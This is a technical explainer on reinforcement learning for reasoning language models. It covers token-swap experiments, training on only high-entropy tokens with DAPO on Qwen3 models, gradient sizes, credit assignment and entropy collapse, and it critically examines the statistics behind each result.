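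Counting swaps where both models drew the same token raises the 38 to 75 and DAPO's 280 to 410. Even the smaller counts include some differences that training didn't cause, because two random draws from the same uncertain distribution often differ.

On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 substitutions scored above 14 percent, while SimpleRL itself scored 12.7 percent. Meng and colleagues suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures. But each score comes from 32 responses to each of 30 problems. Random sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so the advantage could easily be chance.

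### What the swaps prove

Part of this result is guaranteed. If we replaced the base model's predictions wherever the two models differed at all, we would simply be running the trained model. With a threshold of $\varepsilon$, some small differences remain. For a version of the procedure that uses KL divergence, Meng and colleagues prove that the remaining difference between the two distributions over whole responses is at most

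$$\varepsilon \times \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where $N_0$ is the number of positions left to the primary model. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and about 900 such positions, the limit is 27 nats, which guarantees very little. The actual difference is much smaller if the models nearly agree at most of those positions. If it averaged 0.00002 nats per position, the total would be 0.018 nats, and by a standard inequality the accuracies could differ by at most about 10 percentage points.

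Recovering the trained model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the swapped tokens are special in themselves. The small number of swaps needed is more informative.

Meng and colleagues also tried random swaps, which improved accuracy much more slowly than targeted ones. This is a weak comparison because the two models nearly agree at most positions, so most random swaps change nothing. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. Taking about 4 percent of tokens from the larger model, where the two models disagreed most, raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 13.0 to 29.1 percent. Taking 25 percent at random raised it to 26.4 percent, and taking the first 25 percent raised it to 25.7 percent. Targeting clearly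 helped the larger model guide the smaller one, but this experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning changed.

In the cross-sampling tests, accuracy rose gradually as swaps accumulated. Meng and colleagues conclude that the gain is spread over many decisions. But the curve is an average over many responses, so it would also rise smoothly if each response had a single decisive swap that came third in one and thirtieth in another. The curve does rule out a gain that always arrives with the first few swaps or only after all of them. Because the swaps happen in the order of the text, the curve also can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their position.

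We can still calculate what an average swap contributes. When the base model writes its own token, its success probability stays the same on average. A swap changes it by an average of

$$\sum_w \bigl(\pi_{\text{RL}}(w) - \pi_{\text{base}}(w)\bigr)\, V(w)$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}(w)$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}(w)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $w$, and $V(w)$ is the base model's success probability after writing it. The whole gain in forward cross-sampling is the sum of these effects. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, 38 substitutions added about 17 percentage points, or 0.44 points each. For DAPO, 280 added about 36 points, or 0.13 each. The average substitution is therefore far from the change of 20 points that the phi-4 team used to identify a pivotal token in its example. A few substitutions may still have had effects that large while most of the others did nothing.

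### One opening word and many later ones

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning affects tokens very unevenly. They used a different swapping rule, which takes the trained model's most likely token whenever the two models' first choices differ and otherwise samples from the base model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, this rule replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

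Unlike cross-sampling with a low divergence threshold, this rule doesn't have to come close to reproducing the trained model. If a token has a probability of 0.51 in the base model and 0.99 in the trained model, the rule still uses the base model. The high recovery suggests that most of the gain came from changing which token ranked first, and that raising the probability of tokens that already ranked first added little. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

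Every response from the mixture began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested this opening separately:

| Method | Accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61% |
| "Alright", then the base model's first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% |
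| All swaps from the trained model | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The word "Alright" added 3.2 points, about a third of the gain. The later swaps added another 5.2 points, but an average response had about 250 of them, so each contributed about 0.02 points. The effect of "Alright" is uncertain, since extending it to "Alright, I" halved the effect and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

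An opening can matter much more in other models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), starting every response with the same two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for the version trained with reinforcement learning. The two tokens seem to make the model more likely to write in a way that leads to correct answers. They can't contain a step of the solution, because they are the same for every problem.

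The later swaps are harder to characterize. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 74.7 percent were ordinary changes of wording, 2.2 percent were numbers, and 2.1 percent were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Shen and colleagues classified a third of their substituted tokens as planning tokens, although planning tokens made up only 1.9 percent of the base model's text. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because Shen and colleagues' method replaces tokens only where disagreement is unusually large and uses a much stronger model.

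Making the base model imitate the trained model's visible habits didn't improve its accuracy. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" in place of any section header that directly followed a formula, its accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent.

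## What happens when only high-entropy tokens are trained?

To find out which tokens reinforcement learning needs, researchers have to leave some out of training, because comparing a model before and after training shows only where its predictions changed. Wang and colleagues did this in an experiment they released in June 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS conference that year. They trained three models with ordinary DAPO and, separately, with a version that learns only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The smallest model scored about the same either way, while the two larger ones scored higher with the restricted version.

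### Leaving tokens out of the objective

DAPO's objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, here written $r_{i,t}$, and clips that ratio. Wang and colleagues put one more factor in front of each token's term:

$$J_{\text{high}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\,\min\bigl(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\bigr)$$

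The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.28 with 1.28. The objective therefore stops growing once a token's probability has risen by 28 percent in a correct response or fallen by 20 percent in a wrong one.

The new factor, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]$, is 1 if the token's entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. Tokens with a 0 are called masked and add nothing to the gradient. The program sets $\tau$ for each batch so that a chosen share of the tokens passes, 20 percent in the main experiment. Because the threshold applies to the whole batch, the share can be above or below 20 percent in a single response, depending on how many high-entropy tokens it contains.

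The unmasked tokens in a response still share one advantage, whether or not they affected the answer. The model's predictions at masked positions can still change, because the same weights produce the predictions at every position. Masking also saves little computation, because the model still has to generate every response in full.

### One small batch

Suppose a batch contains two ten-token responses to the coat question. The wrong one is "So we add 25 percent to 60, giving 75" and the correct one is "So we divide 60 by 0.75, which gives 80". Counting each word, number and comma as one token, the entropies might look like this:

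| Position | Wrong response, advantage −1 | Correct response, advantage +1 | Entropy in nats | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So | So | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | we | we | 0.30 | No |
| 3 | add | divide | 0.68 | Yes |
| 4–10 | 25 … 75 | 60 … 80 | At most 0.50 | No |

A fifth of 20 tokens is four, and the fourth-highest entropy is 0.68, so $\tau = 0.68$. In the first update, the contributions from the two copies of "So" cancel exactly because the copies follow the same prefix and have opposite advantages. The rest of the update makes "add" less likely and "divide" more likely. Ordinary DAPO would also lower the probability of every later token in the wrong response, including "25" after "add", and raise the probability of every later token in the correct one.

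The mask keeps the right tokens here only because the choice of method is one of the most uncertain. If each response had also contained a choice of wording with an entropy of 0.80 nats, the mask would have kept those two tokens and dropped "add" and "divide". It would also drop "add" and "divide" in the 99-to-1 version of the problem, where the entropy is 0.056 nats. If a rare response then got the right answer because it wrote "divide", training wouldn't directly reinforce that word.

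### Training and testing the models

Wang and colleagues started from the base versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The training questions came from DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition problems released with *DAPO*. A language model had reworded problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can check easily. If the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for example, the reworded problem asks for $a+b+c$.

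Both versions followed the DAPO recipe, which draws 16 responses to each of 512 questions and makes 16 updates from them, so each update covers 512 responses. If these average 5,000 tokens, an update covers about 2.6 million tokens, of which the mask keeps about 510,000.

Responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long. DAPO penalises responses longer than 16,384 tokens, and the penalty grows linearly to 1 at the limit, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 from its reward. The learning rate, clipping limits and length rules were the same with and without the mask.

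Wang and colleagues tested the models by sampling 16 responses at temperature 1 to every question in six mathematics benchmarks. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct responses after ordinary DAPO, the percentage after masked training, and the difference. The last row gives the average response length in tokens.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.33 → 34.58 (+1.25) | 45.21 → 50.42 (+5.21) | 55.83 → 63.54 (+7.71) |
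| AIME 2025 | 25.42 → 26.25 (+0.83) | 38.13 → 42.92 (+4.79) | 45.63 → 56.67 (+11.04) |
| AMC 2023 | 77.81 → 77.19 (−0.63) | 89.53 → 91.56 (+2.03) | 91.88 → 94.22 (+2.34) |
| MATH500 | 89.24 → 89.70 (+0.46) | 92.23 → 93.59 (+1.37) | 94.36 → 94.88 (+0.52) |
| Minerva | 39.77 → 40.26 (+0.48) | 42.16 → 43.20 (+1.03) | 45.70 → 45.82 (+0.12) |
| OlympiadBench | 56.67 → 57.43 (+0.76) | 61.14 → 64.62 (+3.48) | 66.16 → 69.02 (+2.86) |
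| Average | 53.71 → 54.23 (+0.53) | 61.40 → 64.39 (+2.99) | 66.59 → 70.69 (+4.10) |
| Length | 4,022 → 5,508 (+1,486) | 4,752 → 7,628 (+2,876) | 5,849 → 7,227 (+1,378) |

(A few differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from masking. The average gain rises from 0.53 points for the smallest model to 2.99 for the 14B model and 4.10 for the 32B model, but this trend depends on the two AIME tests, which account for about three quarters of the gain at 32B. On the other four benchmarks, the average gains are 0.27, 1.98 and 1.46 points, so the 32B model gained less than the 14B model. This may be partly because the 32B model already scored above 90 percent on two of the four, which left it little room to improve.

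The paper describes 63.5 and 56.7 percent on AIME as the best scores at the time for a model with fewer than 600 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. These scores are no longer near the frontier. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations in which OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model less than a quarter of the size, scored 67.9 to 71.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 64.2 to 66.7 percent on AIME 2025. The experiment matters because it compares two ways of training the same model.

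### Keeping more tokens, fewer tokens or the opposite ones

Wang and colleagues also compared training curves for different shares of tokens. On the 8B model, training on the top 10, 20 or 50 percent by entropy gave about the same accuracy. On the 14B and 32B models, training on the top 10 percent was slightly worse than training on the top 20, and training on all tokens was clearly worse.

They then trained the 8B model on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy was much lower, even though this version used four times as many tokens as the main one. Every selection that worked included the top 10 percent of tokens by entropy, all of which this version excluded. This is good evidence that the 8B model needed high-entropy tokens to improve.

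This result is weaker evidence about the low-entropy tokens. The model already predicts many of them with near certainty, so training can change little. The paper also discusses training on only the low-entropy tokens just for the 8B model, where masking them hardly changed the final scores. It doesn't test whether they are equally unhelpful at 32B, where dropping them seemed to help most.

Wang and colleagues also left out an obvious control, which is to train a model on a random fifth of the tokens. The 8B result alone could therefore mean that almost any fifth is enough. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) later ran this control on the same base model in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* and found that training on a random fifth came close to full training. Because a random fifth still includes about a fifth of the high-entropy tokens, while the reversed selection includes none, the failure of the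 reversed selection is better evidence about high-entropy tokens than the main 8B comparison is.

The model's average entropy during training was also higher with 20 percent of tokens kept than with 10, 50 or 100 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model explored more varied solutions, which is one of several possible explanations for the gain.

### A coding test and a Llama model

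Wang and colleagues trained the models only on mathematics, so they checked whether the benefit carried over to programming problems from LiveCodeBench, dated August 2024 to February 2025. The 32B models trained on the 10 and 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy both did better than the one trained on all tokens. Accuracy fluctuated so much during training that the published curves are moving averages over ten points.

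This result makes it less likely that masking merely taught the model to handle DAPO-Math-17K. But the models come from the same experiment, so the result isn't an independent comparison of the two training methods. If ordinary DAPO produced an unusually weak 32B model, that model could do badly on both AIME and LiveCodeBench.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model outside the Qwen family, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. When they applied DAPO to it, the model answered only about 1 percent of the training questions correctly and often repeated words. They therefore first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then used the remaining 7,398 questions for reinforcement learning. Masked training again led to higher AIME 2024 scores and longer responses than ordinary DAPO.

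However, both versions scored low, and Wang and colleagues call this result less convincing. It is also a weaker test of another model family because the Llama model was first trained to imitate 10,000 Qwen solutions, and may have learned where Qwen's entropy is high as well as how Qwen solves problems.

### Could the gains be due to chance?

AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so a gain of 11.04 points equals about 3.3 questions. With 16 responses per question, the 32B model gave 272 correct responses out of 480 after masked training and 219 after ordinary DAPO.

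Small benchmarks produce noisy scores. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores from single runs varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. Averaging 16 responses per question reduces this kind of noise by a factor of four. With 480 responses from each model, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most 3.2 points. It would be smaller if the models always solved some questions and never solved others. At 32B, the gain is 3.4 times this maximum on AIME 2025 and 2.4 times on AIME 2024, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain either gain. Both gains are about 1.5 times the maximum at 14B and well below it at 8B.

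OlympiadBench provides stronger support because it has several hundred questions. The same noise is less than one point on this benchmark, while the gains were 3.48 points for the 14B model and 2.86 for the 32B model.

These calculations cover only repeated tests of the same trained models. Training is also random because the model learns from responses it samples, so two runs with identical settings can produce models with different abilities. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars. They also don't explain how they chose the training step behind each score. If they took the best point on each curve, both scores would be somewhat too high, and the score from the noisier curve would be inflated more.

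Li and colleagues did repeat their training runs with Qwen3-8B-Base. They report that the average score on four mathematics benchmarks varied by ±0.47 points for ordinary DAPO and ±1.14 points for training on high-entropy tokens. Their set-up differs from the 2025 experiment's, but with spreads of that size, a gain of 0.53 points would be indistinguishable from no gain.

Masking did better in 17 of the table's 18 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent comparisons would be, because the six benchmarks for each model size test the same two trained models. The table compares only three pairs of training runs, one for each size. If masking made no difference, all three would favour it one time in eight.

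At 32B, training on the top 10 percent of tokens by entropy and training on the top 20 percent both beat ordinary DAPO, so a single lucky masked run can't explain the gain. But both were compared with the same ordinary run, which may have been unlucky. Wang and colleagues say masking stabilized training at 32B, which suggests that the ordinary run was less stable. Explaining the gain at 14B the same way would require a second unlucky ordinary run.

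Repeating the 32B comparison with several random seeds would settle much of this. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists settings for reproducing the experiment with TRL, its open-source training library, including one that selects the top fifth of tokens by entropy. However, TRL doesn't support dynamic sampling, the DAPO step that discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Dynamic sampling gave the largest improvement when DAPO's techniques were added one at a time, from 42 to 50 percent on AIME 2024, so a run without it would be an imperfect repetition.

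### Longer responses

Masked training also increased the average response length by 1,378 tokens (24 percent) for the 32B model and 2,876 tokens (61 percent) for the 14B model. Longer responses give a model room to check its work or try another method, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning rather than better choices at individual tokens.

Length alone doesn't explain the pattern on AIME 2025:

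| Model | Length after ordinary DAPO | Length after masked training | Increase | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,916 | 8,120 | 37% | 0.83 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,057 | 12,060 | 71% | 4.79 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 9,037 | 11,842 | 31% | 11.04 points |

The 8B model wrote 37 percent more and barely improved, while the 32B model improved most with the smallest relative increase in length. But a larger model may make better use of extra tokens, so these figures don't rule out length as a cause of the 32B model's improvement.

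Another result suggests that length does matter. Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training the masked 32B model. Its responses became longer, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54 to 68.12 percent. This gain of 4.58 points is more than half as large as the gain from masking, although some of it may come from the additional training. They didn't extend the ordinary 32B run similarly, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the two models would have remained.

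Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the models with the same number of tokens per question. For instance, they could let the model with shorter responses produce more of them and take a majority vote, or train the ordinary version until its responses are equally long. So far, masking has improved accuracy but also used more computation for every answer.

### Dividing by all the tokens

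The masked objective still divides by $N$, the total number of tokens in the group, although only a fifth of them contribute to it. Dividing by the number of selected tokens would make the objective five times as large. Wang and colleagues therefore changed both the scale of the objective and the tokens it trains on, and a smaller scale could act like a lower learning rate.

The optimiser probably cancels most of this. The DAPO recipe uses AdamW, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $m$, and another of its square, $v$. Apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights slightly, each step is

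$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes five times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both become five times smaller, and the step stays almost the same. The cancellation fails if the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters, or if the program caps the total gradient before the optimiser uses it. A cap shortens large gradients and leaves small ones alone, so it could affect ordinary DAPO more than the masked version.

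The gradient probably doesn't shrink fivefold, because the masked tokens contributed less to it than their number suggests. *GMTS* (2026) shows that a token's entropy is linked to the size of its gradient. Masking also changes the direction of the update, which the optimiser can't undo.

A direct test would train the 32B model with both divisors. Li and colleagues compared the divisors on Qwen3-8B-Base, but they selected tokens by how widely the model spread its attention over the earlier text. Training on the tokens with the most widely spread attention often collapsed, and changing the divisor affected the severity of the failures but did not prevent them.

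## Why would training on most tokens add little or do harm?

Leaving 80 percent of the tokens out of training barely changed Qwen3-8B's scores and seemed to raise those of the 14B and 32B models. Confident predictions produce small gradients, which is enough to explain why omitting most of them has little effect, but not why scores would rise. If the larger models did improve, training on the omitted tokens must have done some harm, for instance by reinforcing rare mistakes, adding noise to each update or making the model overconfident.

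### The size of one token's gradient

A policy gradient acts on the log-probability of each token the model wrote. If $z_j$ is the model's output score for token $j$ and the model wrote token $w$, then

$$\log p_w = z_w - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_w}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j=w] - p_j$$

Rewarding $w$ therefore raises its own score in proportion to $1-p_w$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The length of this gradient is

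$$G_w = \sqrt{(1-p_w)^2 + \sum_{j\ne w} p_j^2}$$

With two possible tokens, it takes these values:

| Probabilities | Entropy in nats | Gradient if the model writes the likely token | Gradient if it writes the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 1.40 |

A token with a probability of 0.99 thus has a gradient one fiftieth as large as that of a token with a probability of 0.5. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at every layer of the network, the size of the gradient from a token with probability $p$ lies between two fixed multiples of $1-p$, as long as no layer stretches or shrinks signals without limit. In the paper's measurements, the gradient over all the model's weights was also roughly proportional to $1-p$. *GMTS*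 shows that, for tokens the model was nearly certain to write, the gradient shrinks at about the same rate as the entropy.

Half of Qwen3-8B's tokens have an entropy below 0.01 nats, and almost all of these have gradients below 0.003. A 10,000-token trace has about 5,000 such tokens. Even if their gradients all pointed in the same direction, they would only add up to about as much as the gradients from 20 tokens where the model is evenly split between two options. The same trace has 2,000 high-entropy tokens, so dropping the low-entropy ones should have very little effect on training.

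Removing terms close to zero shouldn't help much either, because it leaves the update almost unchanged. But the mask that Wang and colleagues used also removed the 30 percent of tokens with an entropy between 0.01 and 0.672 nats. The 80-to-20 choice in the table falls in this range, and its gradients aren't negligible. If training on the omitted tokens did any harm, most of it probably came from these positions or from unlikely tokens at positions with near-zero entropy.

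### Rare tokens at confident positions

At the 99-to-1 position, the unlikely token comes up once in a hundred draws on average, but its gradient is 99 times as large as the likely token's, so it accounts for 99 percent of the average squared gradient there. A mistaken token like this can appear in a response that still reaches the correct answer, and training then strongly reinforces the mistake. An entropy mask drops both the unlikely token and the 99 harmless draws of the likely one.

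Yang and colleagues tested how much unlikely tokens affect training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with GRPO on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Updating the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 produced changes that closely matched those from a full update. This update changed tokens with a probability above 0.75 more than an update computed from those tokens alone. In the full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 in rewarded responses became more likely, although the update was supposed to make all of them more likely.

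This shows that a few large gradients can overwhelm many small ones, but not that unlikely tokens should count for less. Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of unlikely tokens by multiplying each advantage by $\alpha p + 1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the average mathematics score of a 7B model rose from 38.98 to 40.01 percent on one training set and from 39.83 to 41.09 percent on another. But *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a weighting of this form with one that amplifies unlikely tokens, and the latter gave the best overall accuracy.

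*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) agrees with Yang and colleagues. In its data, the frequent tokens with the highest average probability are mostly operators, brackets and variable names, where one error can ruin a solution. Those with the lowest are mostly replaceable words such as "particular". These lists show where an error would be harmful, but they don't show how often the model makes one there.

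Yang and colleagues also found that masking the likely tokens made GRPO clearly worse on the puzzles. The two masks select tokens differently, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the 8B result. At a position where two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an entropy mask with a threshold of 0.672 keeps whichever token the model writes, while a mask that removes every token with a probability above 0.5 keeps the token only if it is the less likely one.

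Researchers have shown by intervention that unlikely tokens dominate an update, but not that this explains the benefit of masking, because the experiments by Yang and colleagues don't separate unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions from those at high-entropy ones. A direct test would remove only the unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions. If this reproduced the 32B gain, these rare slips would be a good explanation for it.

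### Credit for the wrong tokens

In the AIME trace where Qwen3-4B miscalculated a value as 443 and later corrected itself, ordinary GRPO would reward the wrong number as much as the correction. Such errors average out over many responses, as they did for "So" in the coat problem. To see why, we can divide the shared credit into three parts:

$$R - V_0 = \sum_{s<t} A_s \; + \; A_t \; + \; \sum_{s>t} A_s$$

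The first sum measures how well the response had gone before token $t$. It is the same whichever token the model writes next, and multiplying it by the gradient gives zero on average, because

$$\sum_w \pi(w)\,\nabla \log \pi(w) = \sum_w \nabla \pi(w) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The last sum measures how well things went after the token, and it averages to zero whichever token the model wrote. Only $A_t$ remains, so on average shared credit updates the model in the same direction as exact credit, apart from the effects of clipping.

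The cancellation depends on treating all possible tokens at a position alike. An entropy mask does this because it depends on the model's uncertainty before the draw. A mask based on the probability of the drawn token treats the possible tokens differently, so it can reward or punish a token for how well the response was already going.

In any single update, the two sums don't cancel, and they are usually much larger than $A_t$. If a response succeeds half the time, its reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. For a token that changes the success probability by 0.01, it would take about 2,500 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. The word "add" in the coat problem has an effect of −0.41 and stands out after about ten samples. Long responses also soon diverge, so the model rarely writes the same token twice after the same prefix. Averaging therefore has to happen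 across similar prefixes, through the weights they share.

*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes a case where sharing weights does harm. It proves that if all the responses in a group have similar gradients, and the gradients of the wrong responses are large enough, one update makes every response in the group less likely, including the correct ones.

Noise from shared credit could explain why dropping tokens helps, but not simply because there are so many of them. The noise from a position is roughly the variance of the reward multiplied by the average squared gradient, which works out as

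$$\text{noise} \approx V_0(1-V_0)\Bigl(1-\sum_j p_j^2\Bigr)$$

When $V_0$ is 0.5, this is 0.125 for an even choice and 0.005 for a 99-to-1 choice. Confident positions therefore contribute little noise or signal, and most of the noise comes from positions the mask keeps.

Masking low-entropy tokens could still improve the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, with even odds at one position and 99-to-1 odds at another, and the better token raises the probability of success by the same amount at both. Detecting that effect takes about 25 times as many samples at the 99-to-1 position, so dropping such positions loses little information relative to the noise it removes. The benefit should be small, however, and it would disappear if the dropped positions mattered more than the others.

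None of the masking results tests this explanation directly. Li and colleagues found that an 8B model trained on a random fifth of the tokens did almost as well as one trained on all of them. Discarding tokens at random shouldn't reduce noise relative to signal, so noise from individual tokens probably didn't limit that model. A clearer test would repeat the 32B comparison with more responses per update. Larger batches average out noise, so the advantage of masking should shrink if noise explains it.

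### How rewards change entropy

Many researchers worry more about entropy collapse, a lasting effect of training in which a model's average entropy falls sharply. This often happens as the model learns from its own correct answers. Its responses become more alike, and it has fewer chances to discover a better method.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this pattern in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. They fitted the benchmark score $R$ and the average entropy $H$ with

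$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given run. The formula implies that the model buys accuracy with entropy and can't score higher than $b-a$, the value at zero entropy. According to a 2025 blog post summarizing the paper, which describes experiments with 11 models, entropy fell by 73 percent in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, while the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain.

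To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues calculated how a small change in the output scores affects entropy. At a single position,

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(w),\, \Delta z_w\bigr)$$

where the covariance is an average over the tokens the model might write. It is positive when the scores of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. A simple policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ changes each score by $\eta\,\pi(w) A(w)$ on average, which gives

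$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi(w),\, \pi(w)A(w)\bigr)$$

Suppose the model writes "divide" with probability 0.8 and "add" with probability 0.2, and succeeds 90 percent of the time after "divide" and 20 percent after "add". The advantage is +0.14 for "divide" and −0.56 for "add", and the covariance is 0.050. With $\eta = 1$, one update lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.45 nats because "divide", already the likely token, becomes more likely.

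If the model instead writes "add" with probability 0.8, the advantages are −0.14 for "add" and +0.56 for "divide". The covariance is −0.050, and the entropy rises by 0.050. Entropy keeps rising with training until the two words are equally likely, then falls as "divide" becomes more likely than "add". Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal part of learning the right choice.

### Testing the covariance account

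Cui and colleagues had reported that the measured covariance and the change in entropy matched exactly. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) checked the formula during training in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, they found only weak correlations between the two. They suggest the optimiser may be responsible, because the formula assumes plain gradient steps while they trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step. The formula can still identify which updates raise or lower entropy, but it doesn't reliably predict the change from one step to the next.

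They also changed which tokens Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from. These are the results after training, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Final entropy | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or above | 0.015 | 42.30% | 67.65% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or below | 0.884 | 42.70% | 73.49% |
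| Upper clipping limit raised from 1.20 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 43.96% | 73.80% |
| Bonus that keeps entropy near its starting value | 0.309 | 45.35% | 73.75% |
| Clip-Cov, which masks some high-covariance tokens | 0.209 | 44.96% | 75.83% |
| Random mask on the same share of tokens, all with positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.88% | 73.13% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse. They argue that likely tokens appear more often in correct answers, so the model is rewarded more often for writing them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a likely token also gets a smaller update each time. In the 80-to-20 example, the likelier token comes up four times as often as the other, but its gradient is a quarter as large.

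Making right answers more likely is the same as making wrong answers less likely, because their probabilities add up to 1. For any one question, the average update from correct responses therefore points in the same direction as the average update from wrong ones. The large difference between the second and third rows must come from something these averages leave out.

Clipping is a likely cause. An unlikely token's probability changes by a larger percentage than a likely token's, so it reaches the clipping limit sooner. The limit stops unlikely tokens from gaining probability in correct answers, which would have raised the entropy, and from losing probability in wrong answers, which would have lowered it. Both effects match the table, as does the jump in entropy when the researchers raised the upper limit. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow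 Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that a higher limit preserves updates that increase entropy. Clipping isn't the only cause, though. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, entropy still fell from about 0.37 before training to 0.118 with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect.

### Does keeping entropy high improve accuracy?

The final entropies in the table differ by a factor of about 60, but accuracy per attempt ranges only from 42.3 to 45.7 percent, even including the best method that Jin and colleagues tried. Entropy seems to matter more for how many problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. On this measure, the three rows with the most entropy are all more than two points above ordinary GRPO, and the row with the least entropy has the lowest score.

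With entropy held near its starting value, the model still improved, and its final accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO. A model therefore doesn't have to lose entropy to gain accuracy. The formula from Cui and colleagues describes runs without entropy control, in which entropy and accuracy changed together.

Other results are just as mixed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model scored 71.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 77.2 percent for the best method. A 7B run with Clip-Cov, which is meant to protect entropy, collapsed from 60.8 percent accuracy to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, reports low entropy in runs where the model was sharpening useful skills, and erratic accuracy in a run where entropy stayed high.

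Some evidence suggests larger models benefit more from protecting entropy. Cui and colleagues added a penalty, KL-Cov, that restrains changes to high-covariance tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing their experiments, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B. But Jin and colleagues tested KL-Cov on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got 43.54 percent, slightly below GRPO's 44.99.

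### Masking tokens the model has mastered

The experiment in *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training on confident tokens does harm. The researchers define a well-mastered positive token as one that appears in a correct answer and has a probability of at least 0.99. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without masking these tokens. In all three models, entropy fell during ordinary training and rose with masking.

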